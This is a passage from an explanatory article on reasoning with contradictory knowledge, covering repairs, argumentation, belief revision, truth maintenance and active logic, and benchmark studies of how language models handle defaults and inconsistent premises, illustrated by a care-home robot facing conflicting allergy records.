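A care home may have reason to trust the hospital's records more than the family doctor's. The preferred repair then contains the hospital's record, and the robot can conclude that it should withhold Ana's penicillin. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024) draws conclusions from preferred maximal consistent subsets in this way, as did an earlier system by Gerhard Brewka.

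A program can compare repairs in several ways. If a skin test confirms Ana's allergy, a program that prefers repairs with more facts would favour the allergy, since two records support it and one opposes it. But if the second record were only a copy of the first, the program would count the same evidence twice. A program could instead sort the facts into levels of reliability, where one fact at a higher level outweighs any number at lower levels. It could also give each fact a weight and add up the weights, which allows many weak records to outweigh a strong one but requires somebody to choose the weights.

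A wrong ranking may leave the robot worse off than no ranking. When the robot treated the two records equally, it had no sceptical answer about withholding penicillin. After someone ranks the hospital first, "withhold" becomes both sceptical and uncontested among the preferred repairs, none of which contains the doctor's record. If the hospital was wrong, the robot now has a false conclusion and no sign of disagreement. A sensible precaution is to run the query with and without the ranking and flag any conclusion that depends on it.

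In *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*, Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues describe another problem, the *drowning effect*. Some methods work down a ranking until they reach a contradiction, then ignore everything not ranked above it. If the care home ranked Ana's two conflicting records above Ben's, such a method would ignore Ben's diabetes, although no other record contradicts it. Benferhat and colleagues consider this a milder form of explosion, and avoid it by choosing among consistent subsets.

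Ranking thousands of facts by hand is impractical, so *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues, 2025) lets users write general preference rules. One rule favours newer facts, and another favours "full professor" over "associate professor" because universities promote associate professors to full professor. Such rules can clash. For example, the care home might prefer newer records and also prefer the hospital's records to the doctor's. If the doctor's record for Ana is newer, each of her records outranks the other. The system detects these cycles and offers several ways to break them.

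Priorities also make easily computed answers hard to compute. In *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases*, Bienvenu and Bourgaux (2020) compare how the computation required for DL-Lite grows with the number of facts. The preferred repairs they consider include *Pareto-optimal* ones. A repair is Pareto-optimal if no one can improve it by adding a fact that outranks every fact removed to make room for it.

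| Kind of answer | Ordinary repairs | Pareto-optimal repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested | As easy as an ordinary database query | coNP-complete |
| Sceptical | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Credulous | As easy as an ordinary database query | NP-complete |

If facts have no priorities, a program can find out whether a fact is contested by looking for one other fact that conflicts with it. When some facts take priority over others, a third fact may override the conflicting one, and a fourth may override the third, so the program may have to follow long chains of conflicts.

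### Argumentation frameworks

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a general way to handle such chains in 1995. An *argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. It leaves out what the arguments are about. Here is a small example from the care home, which trusts the hospital more than the doctor:

- A: The family doctor found no allergy, so Ana can have penicillin.
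- B: The hospital recorded an allergy, so Ana cannot have penicillin.
- C: The hospital's record belongs to another patient called Ana, so it is no reason to withhold the drug.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Because of the care home's ranking, A does not attack B.

A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. We build the *grounded extension* by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding every argument the set defends. First we add C, which has no attackers. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so we then add A. A further round adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C}. If someone showed that the record did belong to this Ana, we would remove C and the grounded extension would become {B}, so the method is nonmonotonic.

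When two arguments attack each other and no other argument is involved, as in the Nixon diamond, the grounded extension contains neither. A less cautious approach uses *stable extensions*, which are sets of arguments that do not attack each other but together attack every argument outside the set. The Nixon diamond has two, one for each side, but some frameworks have none. For example, if three clerks each argue that the next one's entries are unreliable, and the third accuses the first, no set of their arguments is stable.

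Repairs can be described in terms of argumentation by treating each fact as an argument that attacks the facts it conflicts with, except those that outrank it. Bienvenu and Bourgaux prove that the Pareto-optimal repairs are then exactly the stable extensions. The grounded extension is the set of facts that all repairs share if there are no priorities. When there are priorities, it contains only facts found in every Pareto-optimal repair, and a program can compute it quickly in languages such as DL-Lite.

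However, the grounded extension can miss some of those facts. Suppose one nurse places Ana in room 4, an equally reliable nurse places her in room 5, a less reliable old list places her in room 6, and a still less reliable entry marks room 6 as vacant. Each nurse's entry outranks the old list, so every Pareto-optimal repair contains one nurse's entry and the vacancy entry. But the nurses' entries attack each other, so the grounded extension contains neither. Nothing in the extension defeats the old list, which conflicts with the vacancy entry, so the extension omits that entry too.

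This loss may be acceptable in practice. In *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data*, Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues (2026) built the first program to use the grounded extension for querying inconsistent data, and found the extension surprisingly effective at speeding up their system. They also tested globally optimal repairs, a stricter type of preferred repair, which were considerably harder to compute.

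### Measuring inconsistency

An *inconsistency measure* gives a consistent knowledge base a score of zero and an inconsistent one a higher score the more inconsistent it is. *(Neural-Symbolic) Machine Learning for Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) distinguishes measures that focus on the stored sentences from those that focus on the basic sentences within them. The first kind could count minimal conflicts, and the second could count the basic sentences to which LP must give the value "both". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different score, the *level*, which is the smallest number of consistent groups into which the sentences can be divided, so a consistent set has level 1.

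| Knowledge base | Minimal conflicts | Basic sentences with the value "both" | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The care home's five sentences | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, plus a clinic's record that Ana is allergic to neither penicillin nor latex | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Twenty residents, each with two conflicting allergy records | 20 | 20 | 2 |

The clinic's record adds a conflict but no new disputed topic, so only the first score rises. The level is 2 even if twenty residents' allergies are disputed, because all the records of allergies can go in one group and all the denials in another, so it would not help a manager decide which of two databases needs more work. None of these scores measures danger, since a conflict about Ana's birthday would count as much as one about her allergy.

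Many inconsistency measures are slow to compute for large knowledge bases, and the 2025 paper on machine learning studies how to approximate them. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) considers agents that each have a private knowledge base. This kind of measurement might let a hospital and a doctor find out how much their records conflict without sharing them.

### Does it matter how the information is divided?

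The main objection to reasoning from consistent parts is that the results depend on how the information is divided into sentences. In classical logic, two statements have the same consequences whether they are separate or joined by "and", but here the consequences can differ. Suppose the family doctor reported on both residents, and a clerk replaced sentences 2 and 4 with a single sentence: "Ana is not allergic to penicillin, and Ben is diabetic". The maximal consistent subset with the hospital's record must now leave out the whole report, including Ben's diabetes, so "no sugar for Ben" is no longer a sceptical conclusion. If the clerk joined all five original sentences into one, the only consistent subset would be empty.

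Minimally inconsistent LP does not have this problem. It treats the combined report exactly like the two separate sentences, so the robot can still conclude that Ben is to get no sugar.

The row is the standard unit of a database, but designers decide what goes into it. A table of residents might have two rows for Ana, one listing her as allergic and the other as not allergic, with both listing her as vegetarian. Each repair deletes one row, and both repairs keep her listed as vegetarian, so her diet is a sceptical answer. It is not uncontested, because neither row is in both repairs. It would be uncontested if the designer had put diets in a separate table.

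Storing a conclusion can also change the answers. Both repairs imply that Ana is on the second floor, but this conclusion did not count as uncontested when the program had to derive it from the entries about her room. If a clerk enters it as a separate fact, it becomes uncontested because nothing contradicts it.

Programs can reduce this effect by adding derived facts before they look for repairs. *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics* (2024) includes one such method, CAR, in its comparison. But Bienvenu and Bourgaux show that CAR can give answers that no consistent part of the original data supports. If everyone in room 4 has a sea view and everyone in room 5 has a balcony, a program could derive a sea view from the entry placing Ana in room 4 and a balcony from the entry placing her in room 5. Neither derived fact contradicts anything, so the program would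 conclude that Ana has both, even if no room in the building has both.

The objection is strongest when the division is arbitrary, as it was when the clerk combined the statements about Ana and Ben. But sometimes the division carries useful information. If the doctor filled in a form for the wrong patient, everything on it is suspect, and it makes sense to reject the whole form. If he ticked one wrong box, the other boxes are still good evidence. A designer can allow for both kinds of mistake by storing each box as a separate fact, with a note of which form it came from.

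## How can a system detect a contradiction and revise its beliefs while it runs?

Repairs and consistent subsets let a robot answer questions from a contradictory knowledge base without changing it. But a robot that runs for years also has to correct its records, often while new ones are still arriving. Changing beliefs to accept information that conflicts with them is called *belief revision*. The standard theory describes what a good revision should achieve, and truth maintenance systems and active logic are ways for a program to carry it out.

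### Expansion, contraction and revision

The standard theory of belief revision is called *AGM*, after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces it partly to earlier work by Alchourrón and Makinson on how legal codes change.

In AGM, an agent's beliefs form a *belief set*, K, which contains all the logical consequences of its own members. Nobody knows every consequence of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a belief set as what someone is committed to believing. There are three ways to change it:

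- *Expansion*, written K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that now follows, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply p.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes as much as consistency requires.

The *Levi identity* builds revision from the other two:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first gives up the negation of the new sentence, then adds the sentence itself. If it added the sentence first, it would briefly hold a contradiction, and a belief set that contains a contradiction contains every sentence.

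Suppose the care-home robot has the hospital's record of Ana's allergy, the rule about withholding penicillin, and the two sentences about Ben. It then receives the family doctor's record, which states that Ana is not allergic. The robot contracts its beliefs by "Ana is allergic" and expands the result by "Ana is not allergic".

AGM has six basic postulates for revision. *Success* requires the new sentence to be among the revised beliefs, and *consistency* requires those beliefs to be consistent unless the new sentence contradicts itself. The robot's revision meets both.

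Contraction usually requires choosing which beliefs to give up. In AGM's *partial meet contraction*, the agent considers the largest parts of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence. A selection function picks the best of these parts, and the agent keeps only the beliefs that all the chosen parts share. Gärdenfors suggested giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, so an agent would normally give up a single fact before a law of nature. Many participants in Elio's experiments did the opposite and doubted the rule.

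The basic postulates still allow some very bad revisions. One operation satisfies them all, but whenever there is a conflict it discards every earlier belief and keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. If a robot using it believed that Ana had an allergy and then heard that she has none, it would also forget Ben's diabetes. Researchers have therefore proposed further postulates to protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

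### Why belief bases suit computers better

A belief set is infinite. If it contains "Ana is allergic", it also contains "Ana is allergic or the kitchen is on fire" and infinitely many similar sentences. A program can instead store a *belief base*, a set of sentences that the agent holds independently, and derive other sentences when it needs them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed much of the theory of belief bases.

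The hospital's record and rule 3 imply that the robot should withhold penicillin from Ana. In a belief set, this conclusion has the same standing as the record, so the robot could keep it after giving up the record. In a belief base, the robot loses the conclusion when it gives up the record, and then has no instruction either to withhold penicillin or to give it.

Belief sets can also bring back beliefs that an agent had good reason to drop. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. The reader then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Under AGM's *recovery* postulate for contraction, the reader must then believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. The original belief set also contained "if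 Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which follows from her having a son, and recovery requires the reader to keep that sentence. A belief base need not contain it, so the reader can believe that she had a child without believing that she had a son.

A base also preserves differences in why people hold the same beliefs. Suppose Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Both therefore expect Smith to vote for the subsidy. If they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob does not.

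A belief base can recover from a contradiction, which is its most useful difference from a belief set for a system with conflicting records. Only one belief set is inconsistent, the set of all sentences, so an agent that reaches it can no longer tell which beliefs it started with. The care home's belief base still contains only its five sentences, even though two of them conflict. The robot can restore consistency by removing some of them, an operation that Hansson called *consolidation*. If it has no preference between the two records, partial meet contraction removes both and leaves rule 3 and the sentences about Ben.

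A belief base also allows *external revision*, which adds the new sentence and then removes its negation. The agent briefly holds both, like Perlis's man who sees his wife's car on the road while believing it is at the garage. Neither external revision nor consolidation records that a conflict occurred. After the robot removes both records on Ana, nothing in its belief base shows that anyone suspected an allergy.

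### Does the newest information always win?

Perlis objects to the success postulate, which he calls "recency-prejudice". He argues that in everyday life the evidence for a new belief is often too weak to justify keeping it for long. In the care home, the doctor's record replaces the hospital's only because it arrived later. If the two had arrived in the opposite order, the robot would have ended up believing in the allergy.

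In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed an influential addition to AGM, a set of postulates for repeated revisions. Under one of them, if a second report contradicts the first, the agent ends up with the same beliefs as if it had heard only the second. Suppose the robot believes the hospital, then accepts the doctor's denial, and then hears from a nurse that Ana is allergic after all. It ends up with the same beliefs as if the doctor had never written.

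Theorists have developed forms of *non-prioritised revision*, in which an agent need not accept new information:

| Method | How the robot treats the doctor's record |
|---|---|
| Semi-revision | It adds the record, then restores consistency by giving up whichever record it values less |
| Screened revision | It rejects the record if it conflicts with a protected belief, such as the result of a skin test |
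| Credibility-limited revision | It accepts the record only if it is on a list of credible sentences |
| Selective revision | It can accept part of the record, such as a statement that Ana has no latex allergy |

Selective revision fits Perlis's newspaper reader, who accepted the report of a planet's wobble but not that the planet was Mars.

These methods answer the objection to the success postulate, but they depend on somebody supplying the values, protected beliefs or credible sentences. They also leave out the period in which an agent has noticed a conflict and is still investigating it, which is much of what interests Perlis. AGM has no explicit representation of time. It takes a set of beliefs and a new sentence, and returns another set of beliefs.

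Favouring the newest information makes more sense when the world has changed. Researchers call revising beliefs after such a change *updating*, to distinguish it from learning more about an unchanged situation. Suppose there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. Someone who learns that it is a book should conclude that there is no magazine. But if they learn instead that a visitor has just put a book there, they should not rule out the magazine, because it may have been on the table already.

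Dates can help a system distinguish a change over time from a contradiction. If Ana was allergic in 2010 and is not allergic now, both records may have been correct when they were written. A robot that stores the dates can keep both records and use the newer one when it gives her the evening medicine. If both records describe her present condition, the dates do not show which is right.

### Recording the reasons for each belief

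To decide which beliefs to give up, a program needs a record of the reasons for each one. In the late 1970s Jon Doyle, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a *truth maintenance system* to keep this record. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes it as an independent module that maintained beliefs for general problem-solving programs.

Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, explains that the system attaches a justification to each fact. A justification may consist of other beliefs, or of the absence of a belief, which allows the program to make assumptions. In the care home, the system could record these reasons:

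| Belief | Reason |
|---|---|
| a. The hospital's record is reliable | No belief that it is unreliable |
| b. The doctor's record is reliable | No belief that it is unreliable |
| c. Ana is allergic to penicillin | Belief a, and what the hospital wrote |
| d. Ana is not allergic to penicillin | Belief b, and what the doctor wrote |
| e. Penicillin is to be withheld from Ana | Belief c and rule 3 |
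| f. Ben is to get no sugar | His diabetes and rule 5 |

When c and d conflict, the system follows their reasons back to assumptions a and b. It records that a and b cannot both hold, so that the program does not repeat the mistake. If the program then gives up a, beliefs c and e lose their support and the system withdraws them. Belief f depends on neither assumption, so it stays.

Doyle called this *dependency-directed backtracking*. A simpler program might undo its latest assumptions first, wasting time on ones unrelated to the contradiction, such as that Ben would want lunch at noon. Tracing the reasons narrows the search to the two medical records, but does not determine which is wrong.

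Perlis credits Doyle with one of the earliest theories of common-sense reasoning that allowed new beliefs to contradict old ones. Purang (2001), in *Alma/Carne*, objects that a truth maintenance system resolves contradictions in a separate process while the main reasoner waits. For example, a robot that finds conflicting medical records may need its ordinary knowledge about hospitals, doctors and allergies to work out which record to trust. Purang therefore argues that resolving a contradiction should be part of the same reasoning as everything else.

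### Active logic and its clock

Perlis and his colleagues at the University of Maryland developed *active logic* to try to detect contradictions and revise beliefs in systems that have to reason while time passes and new information arrives. *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, an early account by Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, treats correcting an error and withdrawing a default conclusion as much the same thing.

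Inferences in active logic take place in numbered steps. *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* suggests a tenth of a second for each, roughly the time a person needs for an elementary mental task. At every step, the *clock rule* replaces the reasoner's belief about the time:

Step t: Now(t)

Step t + 1: Now(t + 1)

In active logic, the present moves forward as a program reasons, so the program can allow for the time its own reasoning takes. Ordinary temporal logics can describe the past and the future, but their present stays fixed during a proof. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a reasoner that has a lunch appointment at noon and has decided to start walking at 11:45. When the clock reaches 11:45, the reasoner combines the time with that decision and concludes one step later that it should walk.

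Another rule records contradictions:

Step t: P, ¬P

Step t + 1: Contra(P, t)

Contra(P, t) means that the reasoner held both P and its negation at step t. This is a true statement about the reasoner's beliefs, even though either P or its negation is false. The reasoner can therefore safely use it as a premise in a rule such as "if two records about an allergy conflict, ask for a skin test".

*Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world* (Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, 2008) sets out exact rules for what happens to other beliefs. An *inheritance* rule carries a belief forward to the next step unless its negation is also present, so neither side of a direct contradiction is carried forward by this rule. The paper's version of modus ponens also excludes any premise whose negation is present. These restrictions keep the program from reasoning from the contradictory beliefs while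 it deals with the conflict.

### Ana's records, step by step

Suppose that the robot starts with the hospital's record and that the doctor's arrives two steps later:

| Step | New in the knowledge base | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana is allergic; rule 3; Ben is diabetic; rule 5 | The robot's starting beliefs |
| 2 | Withhold penicillin from Ana; no sugar for Ben | Modus ponens |
| 3 | Ana is not allergic | The doctor's record arrives |
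| 4 | Contra(Ana is allergic, 3) | The contradiction rule |

At step 4 the robot can no longer use either record. Its conclusion about Ben carries forward as usual, since nothing contradicts it.

The instruction to withhold penicillin is harder to handle. The robot derived it from the hospital's record, which is now in doubt, but no sentence in the knowledge base contradicts it. Under the basic inheritance rule, the robot keeps the instruction indefinitely, even though the only reason for it is gone. Anderson and colleagues let designers change the conditions for inheritance.

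Alma, the program that Purang describes, instead marks both sides of the contradiction as *distrusted*, together with everything it derived from them. Alma can still examine a distrusted sentence but cannot use it as a premise. The instruction to withhold penicillin would therefore be distrusted too, leaving the robot with no usable instruction about the tablet.

Distrusting the consequences also prevents a delayed explosion. Suppose the robot has a rule for addition and, at step 2, used it to infer "Ana is allergic or Ben is to get sugar" from the hospital's record. If the robot still trusted this sentence when the staff later decided that the doctor was right, it could use disjunctive syllogism to conclude that Ben is to get sugar. Alma would have distrusted the "or" sentence along with the hospital's record.

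Once the program has reason to trust one side, it can *reinstate* that side. A designer might write a rule that reinstates whichever record agrees with a skin test. If the test confirmed the allergy, the robot could again use the hospital's record with rule 3, but the doctor's record would remain unavailable.

### When one name refers to two people

Sometimes both sides of a contradiction are correct. Anderson and colleagues imagine a reasoner that believes "John is reading" and "John is wagging his tail". These beliefs do not directly contradict each other, but together they imply that a dog is reading. The reasoner might suspect that "John" refers to both a person and a dog, and replace the name with two others, John1 and John2. It needs time to do this before it draws more conclusions from the idea that a dog is reading.

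The two records on Ana might also describe different patients. The robot could then store "Ana1 is allergic" and "Ana2 is not allergic", which are consistent. It would still have to find out which patient lives in the care home before applying rule 3.

Renaming can remove almost any contradiction, so a program needs evidence that there are two people named Ana. Different dates of birth would be good evidence. If there is only one Ana, splitting her in two would hide a real disagreement, and the robot might give penicillin to someone who is allergic to it.

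### Hidden contradictions and other limits

Active logic detects only direct contradictions, so it misses any other conflict until its inferences produce both a sentence and its negation. Anderson and colleagues accept this limit because no program can find every hidden contradiction.

A contradiction can cause trouble before the program notices it. To model a reasoner that has overlooked one, Anderson and colleagues use an *apperception function*, which labels the symbols in the reasoner's beliefs so that two occurrences of the same sentence can look like different sentences. After direct contradictions are removed, a conclusion about the world follows in one step if some relabelling makes the remaining beliefs consistent and they imply the conclusion in classical logic. An explicit contradiction never follows, because no consistent set implies one, so explosion fails.

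An earlier version of the theory erased the labels after every step. Johan Hovold, in a master's thesis at Lund University, showed that this version was explosive. With the hospital's record, rule 3 and the doctor's statement that penicillin is not to be withheld, his argument takes two steps:

1. The robot overlooks the hospital's record. From "penicillin is not to be withheld", it infers "if penicillin is to be withheld, Ben is to get sugar", which is valid in classical logic.
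2. The robot now overlooks the doctor's statement. The hospital's record and rule 3 imply that penicillin is to be withheld, so the new sentence implies that Ben is to get sugar.

Anderson and colleagues responded by changing the theory so that it no longer erases the labels. They noted that a working program could still erase them if it lacked the rule used in Hovold's first step. A program with little more than modus ponens and the rules for time, contradictions and inheritance would be safe, but could draw fewer conclusions. They did not determine which larger sets of rules would also be safe.

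Active logic also has no general way to decide which side of a contradiction is right. A program can prefer the side with better evidence, but only if somebody gives it a way to compare the evidence. Anderson and colleagues accept that without one, the reasoner may have to remain uncertain.

The basic rules can even favour one side by accident. After the robot infers the opposite of the doctor's statement that penicillin is not to be withheld, the inheritance rule carries neither sentence forward. But the hospital's record and rule 3 remain, so modus ponens immediately produces "withhold penicillin" again. The doctor's statement does not return, because the robot received it as a report and cannot derive it. The robot therefore follows the hospital without having compared the evidence.

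Choosing which beliefs to keep as time passes is also difficult. Someone who sees rain can assume that it is still raining five minutes later, but not the next day. A mountain will stay where it is for a very long time. Anderson and colleagues know of useful heuristics for particular cases, but no general principle. Because memory is limited, their programs moved beliefs older than a set age out of active memory into a searchable log.

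### What the implementations achieved

In *Consistency at the Core of Commonsense*, Perlis (2011) argues that a modest error-handling component could keep an agent working when inconsistent data would otherwise disable it. The published evidence from implementations is limited. Purang reports that Alma managed the dialogue in a larger planning system, and that a companion program, Carne, could run slow procedures separately. Anderson and colleagues mention "significant practical success" with Alma but give no figures.

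Purang's main test concerned defaults. Alma searches the sentences it has derived so far for a reason against a default, rather than performing the consistency check that default logic requires. If it finds none, it draws the conclusion and corrects it later if necessary. Its answer about whether Joe flies may therefore change twice as it learns that he is an animal, then a bird, then a penguin. When two defaults conflict and neither takes priority, as in the Nixon diamond, it withdraws both conclusions.

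Purang collected 93 problems from the research literature on nonmonotonic reasoning. Alma gave the expected answer to 46 of them and could not solve 23. Purang did not test another 23 but was confident Alma would solve them because they were similar to the ones it had solved. The paper's figure of 75% expected answers includes these untested problems, so the demonstrated success rate was about half.

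The problems also mostly tested whether Alma could reproduce accepted answers about defaults, not how well it could manage a large database with conflicting reports. The problems it could not solve included some that require diagnosis, which means reasoning from a fault back to its cause. Finding out why Ana's records disagree also requires diagnosis.

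## How do language models handle defaults and contradictions?

The methods described so far start from a list of stored sentences. A *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no such list. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it predicts text well, and it answers a question by predicting a reply, one piece at a time. An engineer cannot delete the sentence "amoxicillin is a penicillin" from it, and no definition specifies which conclusions follow from which sentences. Explosion therefore does not arise in the same form. If a nurse gives a model both of Ana's records, no rule of inference leads it from those records to "Ben is to get sugar". But nothing guarantees that its answers will be consistent. It might advise against penicillin, then recommend it when the nurse rewords her question.

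Researchers mostly study how language models handle defaults and contradictions the way psychologists study people's beliefs, by asking many questions and comparing the answers. Their results go out of date quickly because companies replace their models every few months.

### "Birds fly" and "all birds fly"

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default reasoning, including the Nixon diamond. The questions contained all the premises a model needed, so that general knowledge would matter less. Some used invented words, such as "Zarpies live in the ocean" and "Sue is a zarpie". The models answered these much as they answered the ordinary versions, which suggests they were responding mainly to the form of the argument.

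Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 94% on the 15 patterns whose correct answers experts agree on, where guessing would score 50%. Seven models scored close to chance, and three scored far below it. Conflicting defaults were harder for some of the high-scoring models. In the Nixon diamond, where neither conclusion follows, the stronger Claude models were right more than 80% of the time, while versions of GPT-4 ranged from below chance to perfect.

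Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, which often helps with mathematics but usually lowered accuracy here. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points. Three older models, Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2, account for more than half of that drop, and without them the average is about 6 points. Four of the 18 improved, including both versions of GPT-4o, which gained 5 and 17 points. These results cover only the models tested and don't establish a general rule about step-by-step reasoning.

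When Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the faulty reasoning of three models, they found that it sometimes treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", so that a single exception refuted it. Some answers also rejected a conclusion for being uncertain, although the question was only whether it was reasonable. A separate test compared three kinds of question:

| Question | Expected answer | Average share of expected answers, 28 models |
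|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute and Chuck is a cat. Can we reasonably infer that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 81% |
| Cats are cute and Chuck is a cat. Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | No | 25% |
| All cats are cute and Chuck is a cat. Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 75% |

The models wrongly answered "yes" to about three quarters of the second kind of question. They may have treated "cats are cute" as "all cats are cute", ignored the word "deductively", or simply tended to answer "yes".

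One pattern in this test gave the models contradictory premises of the form "All birds fly", "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety does not fly". In classical logic, the first two premises imply that Tweety flies, so the expected answer was "yes", but on average the models gave it only 7% of the time. Most people would probably also say "no". This result is weak evidence about how the models reason, though, because a model can answer "no" just by repeating the third premise.

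The scores measure agreement with experts, whose judgments can differ from those of ordinary people. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite experiments by Elio and Pelletier in which people often declined to apply a default to something that was already an exception to another default. A model that did the same would score lower, even though people often reason this way.

### Withdrawing a conclusion

A default reasoner also has to give up a conclusion when it learns of an exception. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested this in conversations that revealed one fact at a time. A conversation might begin with the default that kitylus are normally deraw and the fact that one creature is a kitylu. The words are meaningless, so a model cannot rely on remembered facts, such as that penguins don't fly. After each new fact, the model had to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the conclusion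 held. A program worked out the correct answers from a formal theory of defaults.

The study tested nine models in 900 conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the right answer about default conclusions in 64% of the easier cases and 55% of the harder ones. It did better on *inheritance*, where a property passes down a hierarchy of classes unless something blocks it, scoring 93% and 97% on the two easier sets.

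Most mistakes went in one direction. Sadhu and colleagues looked at the points where a model had just answered "yes", and compared its accuracy when the next fact supported that answer with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. A large gap means that the model tended to stick to "yes":

| Model | Gap for defaults (percentage points) | Gap for inheritance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
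| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |

GPT-5.1 withdrew a default conclusion in only 3.5% of the cases where it should have. In one of the inheritance tests, it wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of irrelevant facts, while the small Llama-3.1-8B did so after 36%.

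The two rows for Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, show its results with and without a mode in which it writes out its reasoning first. This mode almost removed the gap for defaults, while step-by-step prompting had the opposite effect on many of the older models. Training may explain the difference, because newer *reasoning models* are trained to work through problems at length, whereas Kirkpatrick and Sterken only added an instruction to the question. But GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, still had a gap of 67 points.

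Sadhu and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. It correctly answered "weakened" for 95% of the defeating facts, yet changed its "yes" to the conclusion after only 20% of them. These answers conflict if the new fact defeats the conclusion outright, as it does in the formal theory, but someone who took the fact only as evidence against the conclusion could consistently give both.

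The order of the two questions also mattered. When the question about strengthening came first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on that question for defeating facts fell from 97% to 26%, so its correct labels had depended on answering the other question first. The study has no human comparison and tested only two reasoning configurations. It also does not show what the best models of late 2026 can do, because OpenAI had released successors to GPT-5.1 by the time the study appeared in August 2026.

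### Do a model's answers fit together?

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (June 2025), Lin, Tao and colleagues looked for contradictions among a model's own answers. They gave 12 models lists of items, such as 20 works of art, and asked about every pair in both orders. For example, a model had to say whether *Life of Pi* came out before or after a certain film, and then answer again with the film named first.

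If the answers are consistent, all 20 works can be arranged in a line that agrees with every answer. Otherwise, every arrangement disagrees with some answers. The inconsistency score is the number of answers that disagree with a good arrangement, divided by the number of pairs, which is 190 for 20 works. Finding the best arrangement is too slow in general, so Lin and colleagues used an approximation. A model that answered "before" to every question would score 100%, because it would contradict itself about every pair.

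On the works of art, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave 7 backward answers, a score of 3.7%. GPT-4o scored 4.2% and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 14.7%. The smaller models did much worse, scoring from 23% to 64%. No model was consistent on every task.

A low inconsistency score does not mean the answers are true. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could consistently place every country at the North Pole. Learning more facts does not necessarily make a model more consistent, either. When they trained the small model Qwen2-7B on the dates and locations in their five test sets, it recalled more of them in every set but compared them less consistently. A program can derive which of two events came first once both dates are in a knowledge base with suitable rules, but a language model that can state both dates may still compare them incorrectly.

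### Recognising contradictory premises

Lin and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise a contradiction in what they have just read. They described a fictional map by giving the distance and direction from each place to the next. Suppose B is 3 km east of A, C is 2 km east of B, and A is 4 km east of C. Any two of these statements can be true together, but the three contradict each other because the first two put C 5 km east of A. In 380 cases with contradictory descriptions, the models had to state how two places were related or answer "INCONSISTENT".

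GPT-4o recognised the contradiction in 15% of cases and o4-mini in 99%. The same models' results on maps with no contradiction help to explain the difference:

| Model | Errors in east–west relations on consistent maps | Contradictory maps recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27% | 58% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 6% | 91% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0% | 99% |

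The models that could follow a long chain of directions also recognised when the chain was contradictory. GPT-4o's failure therefore seems to come more from an inability to derive contradictions than from tolerance of them. Active logic is similarly limited when conflicts are hidden. Reasoning models write out the intermediate steps, which can expose the conflict. But in 2025, being a reasoning model was not enough to recognise contradictions reliably, as DeepSeek-R1 scored only 58%.

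The instructions listed "INCONSISTENT" as a possible answer, so the test does not show how often a model would point out an inconsistency unprompted. A model that called every map inconsistent would have scored 100%, and Lin and colleagues do not report how often the models gave that answer for consistent maps.

Test designers must also decide which answer to count as correct when premises contradict each other. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a benchmark for models with publicly downloadable weights, accepts "Indeterminate", although in classical logic every conclusion follows from contradictory premises. Its instructions do not tell models to use that label when premises conflict. The paper acknowledges that a model that answers wrongly may therefore have detected the contradiction but misunderstood the label.

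### When a document contradicts what a model has learned

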